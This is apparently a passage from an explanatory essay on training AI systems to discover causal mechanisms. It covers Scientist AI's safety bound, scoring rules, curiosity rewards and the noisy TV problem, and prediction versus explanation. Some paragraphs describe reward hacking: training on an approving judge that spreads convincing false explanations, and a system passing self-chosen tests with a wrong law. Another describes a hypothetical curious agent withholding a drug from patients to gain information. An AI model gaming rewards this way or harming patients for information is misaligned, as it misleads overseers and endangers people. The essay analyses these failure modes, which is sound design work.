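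R is the share of Predictors that are dangerous before training, taken at the level of prediction error where that share is highest. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality is simple arithmetic, but showing that C and R are small for a real network is difficult. The paper argues that they are small but does not measure them.

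A more important limitation for finding causes is that Scientist AI, like the causal networks pretrained on simulated models, would depend on its prior wherever the data fit competing explanations equally well. By design, it also relies on people or other programs to look for evidence, and the paper's safety guarantee does not cover agents built around the Predictor.

### Rewarding the stated mechanism

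The most direct approach is to have a system write down its causal graph and equations, and reward it for getting them right. This is possible in a simulator because the designers know the true mechanism. The scores in CausaLab and ACED could serve as rewards.

The form of the reward matters. Suppose a system receives the hospital's undated table from a simulator in which both graphs are equally common. If a correct graph earns 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing earns 0.5 on average and an honest "I can't tell" earns nothing, so training will teach the system to guess. A better rule is to ask for the probability of each graph and apply a penalty:

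penalty = (1 − probability given to the true graph)² + (probability given to the false graph)²

A system that reports 50% for each graph always gets a penalty of 0.5. One that picks a graph and reports 100% for it gets a penalty of 0 or 2, which averages 1, so reporting the tie is now the better policy.

The same rule gives the system a reason to experiment. If a trial would show which graph is right, it would reduce the penalty from 0.5 to about 0, so the system should run the trial whenever doing so adds a penalty of less than 0.5. A system rewarded only for predicting the next passive record would gain nothing from the trial and should not run it if doing so adds any penalty. Of the training goals considered so far, only this one makes it worthwhile for the system itself to look for causes.

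A fair score should ignore differences between mechanisms that no experiment could detect. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that their framework can't establish whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the other way round, so either answer should be accepted. The score also requires the system and the examiner to use the same variables, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but may not be possible when a scientist proposes a new variable.

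Training in simulators also works only if the skill carries over to the real world. CauSim's gains carried over only partly to medical programs, which were still simulated.

### When nobody knows the true mechanism

Outside simulators, examiners can instead test a stated mechanism on interventions the system has not seen. The system should give its final account first, and someone else should then choose the tests. Hitchcock and Woodward's altered version of Galileo's law is correct at every height it lists, so a system that gave this law and chose its own tests could pass them all by using only those heights.

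Even random tests can miss a wrong mechanism. Suppose the mechanism predicts the right result for 95% of possible interventions. Ten random tests would expose it only 40% of the time, and 50 would expose it 92% of the time. An examiner who can work out where two accounts predict different results needs only one reliable test, such as releasing the planet from two units away instead of one.

This kind of reward is hard to obtain where experiments are slow. Zitnik notes that in biomedicine, a system would have to learn from a few results that arrive late and contain errors. The system could do most of its practice in simulators, and real experiments could be reserved for checking whether what it learned still works outside them.

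An easier substitute is to have people or another language model judge whether an explanation is convincing, but this rewards whatever convinces the judge. Suppose a judge approves 80% of true explanations and 90% of false ones written to sound familiar and complete, and a model produces equal numbers of each. Under a method like GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average, the true explanations would average 5 percentage points below the overall approval rate of 85%, and the false ones 5 points above it. Training would then make the false explanations increasingly common.

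Judges do make such mistakes, as some of the models in CLEAR-3K and the readers of causally worded abstracts did. A judge can still help check whether an explanation is clear, but the decision about whether it is true should depend on the results of interventions.

### Rewarding curiosity

Developers can also reward an agent for exploring. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what will happen after each action, and its reward is the size of its error:

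reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

Suppose a lever turns on a lamp, and we write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". An agent that knows nothing predicts 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.25. Once it has learned what the lever does, its error and its reward fall to zero, so it moves on to something else. This reward can lead an agent through a large environment without any other goal.

The method fails when something is impossible to predict, such as a television that shows a black (0) or white (1) screen at random. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the agent gets a reward of 0.25 every time it watches. An agent trained to maximise reward will learn about the lever and then spend the rest of its time in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television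 in a simulated maze and gave the agent a remote control. This greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the goal.

Rewarding the agent for learning is better than rewarding it for being surprised. Expected information gain is a reward of this kind. Whatever the agent believes about the lever, it expects a random screen to be black half the time, so watching the screen can't change its beliefs and earns no reward. Pulling the lever earns a reward until the agent is sure what the lever does.

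Even then, the agent may learn the wrong things. If the television showed a thousand different pictures in a fixed order, the agent could get a lot of reward by memorising them. To make it look for causes, designers have to reward only information about the causal graph.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) applies this idea to environments where the causal graph can change. For example, a switch might affect a lamp only when the power is on, so the agent has to find out under which conditions each arrow in the graph applies. It explores these relations through curiosity-driven interventions and updates its set of graphs as it goes. In synthetic tasks and with a robot arm, the agent detected such changes and handled unfamiliar situations well.

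Rewarding curiosity about causes makes an agent seek evidence, which Scientist AI is designed not to do. Because the reward depends on the results of the agent's actions, consequence invariance would rule it out for training the Predictor. A curious agent in charge of the hospital would have a reason to withhold the drug from randomly chosen patients even if earlier trials had nearly settled the question, because each result would still teach it a little. Somebody would have to decide which experiments it may run and how large a penalty each one carries. Like expected information gain in general, the reward also leaves out any graph that the agent has not considered.

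### When prediction is enough

Some decisions need no explanation at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a farmer in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with someone who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The farmer needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The person with the umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, and a barometer is a perfectly good guide. In general, a decision can affect the payoff in two ways:

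change in payoff = direct effect, which depends on the outcome + value of the outcome × the decision's effect on it

An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the second part is zero and a prediction of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance is worth paying for only if the second part is not zero, and estimating that part requires causal inference.

Their medical example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so patients who will soon die of something else get little benefit from the operation. Of the older Americans in their data, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest risk predicted by their model, more than half died in that period. A doctor could use such a prediction without knowing why a patient is at risk.

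This assumes that the surgery itself has little effect on whether patients survive the year. The pneumonia project showed how such an assumption can fail. Before settling for a predictive model, a developer should check whether acting on its predictions would change the outcome it predicts.

Prediction can also be valuable without explanation. Richens and Everitt cite a finding that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did not improve understanding of the chemistry behind them. A chemist who only needs a protein's shape can still use AlphaFold's prediction.

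The true mechanism isn't always the best predictor, either. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli explains this by splitting a model's expected error into three parts:

expected error = unavoidable noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong kind of model, and variance is the error that comes from estimating the model's parameters from limited data. Someone trying to explain an outcome aims to remove the bias, while someone predicting it aims to minimise the combined error from both.

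Suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated causes, each with a standard deviation of 1, plus noise of the same size. The second cause is weak, with an effect of 0.1 per unit. Leaving it out adds a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 to the prediction error. With 50 records, including it adds a variance of about 1/50 = 0.02, because its effect is estimated imprecisely. The false model, which omits the weak cause, will therefore usually predict better. With 1,000 records, the added variance falls to 0.001, and the true model, which includes both causes, predicts better.

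### What explanation costs

A system trained to explain may therefore need more data to match the accuracy of one trained only to predict. More data won't recover all of the lost accuracy. Ignoring colour on the coloured digits lowered accuracy under the training conditions, and so did limiting the orbit network to two positions.

Supplying a causal graph does not always make a model more accurate. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares a model of the environment that receives the correct graph with one that doesn't. When both observed the whole environment and trained on matching data, they made equally large errors under new conditions. The graph helped when the models observed only part of the environment, because it stopped errors from spreading between unrelated variables. Learning a reliable causal model from raw sensor readings and few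 interventions proved practically impossible.

Experiments can also do harm. In the trial that would settle the question about the hospital's drug, about 200 of the 400 patients would go without it. If the drug works, about 20 of those 200 would miss a recovery they would have made with it. But if the hospital relied on the association in its records and stopped prescribing the drug, ten fewer patients in every 100 would recover than if everyone were treated. After 200 patients, that mistake would have led to as many lost recoveries as the trial, and the losses would continue until someone learned why the treated patients had done worse.
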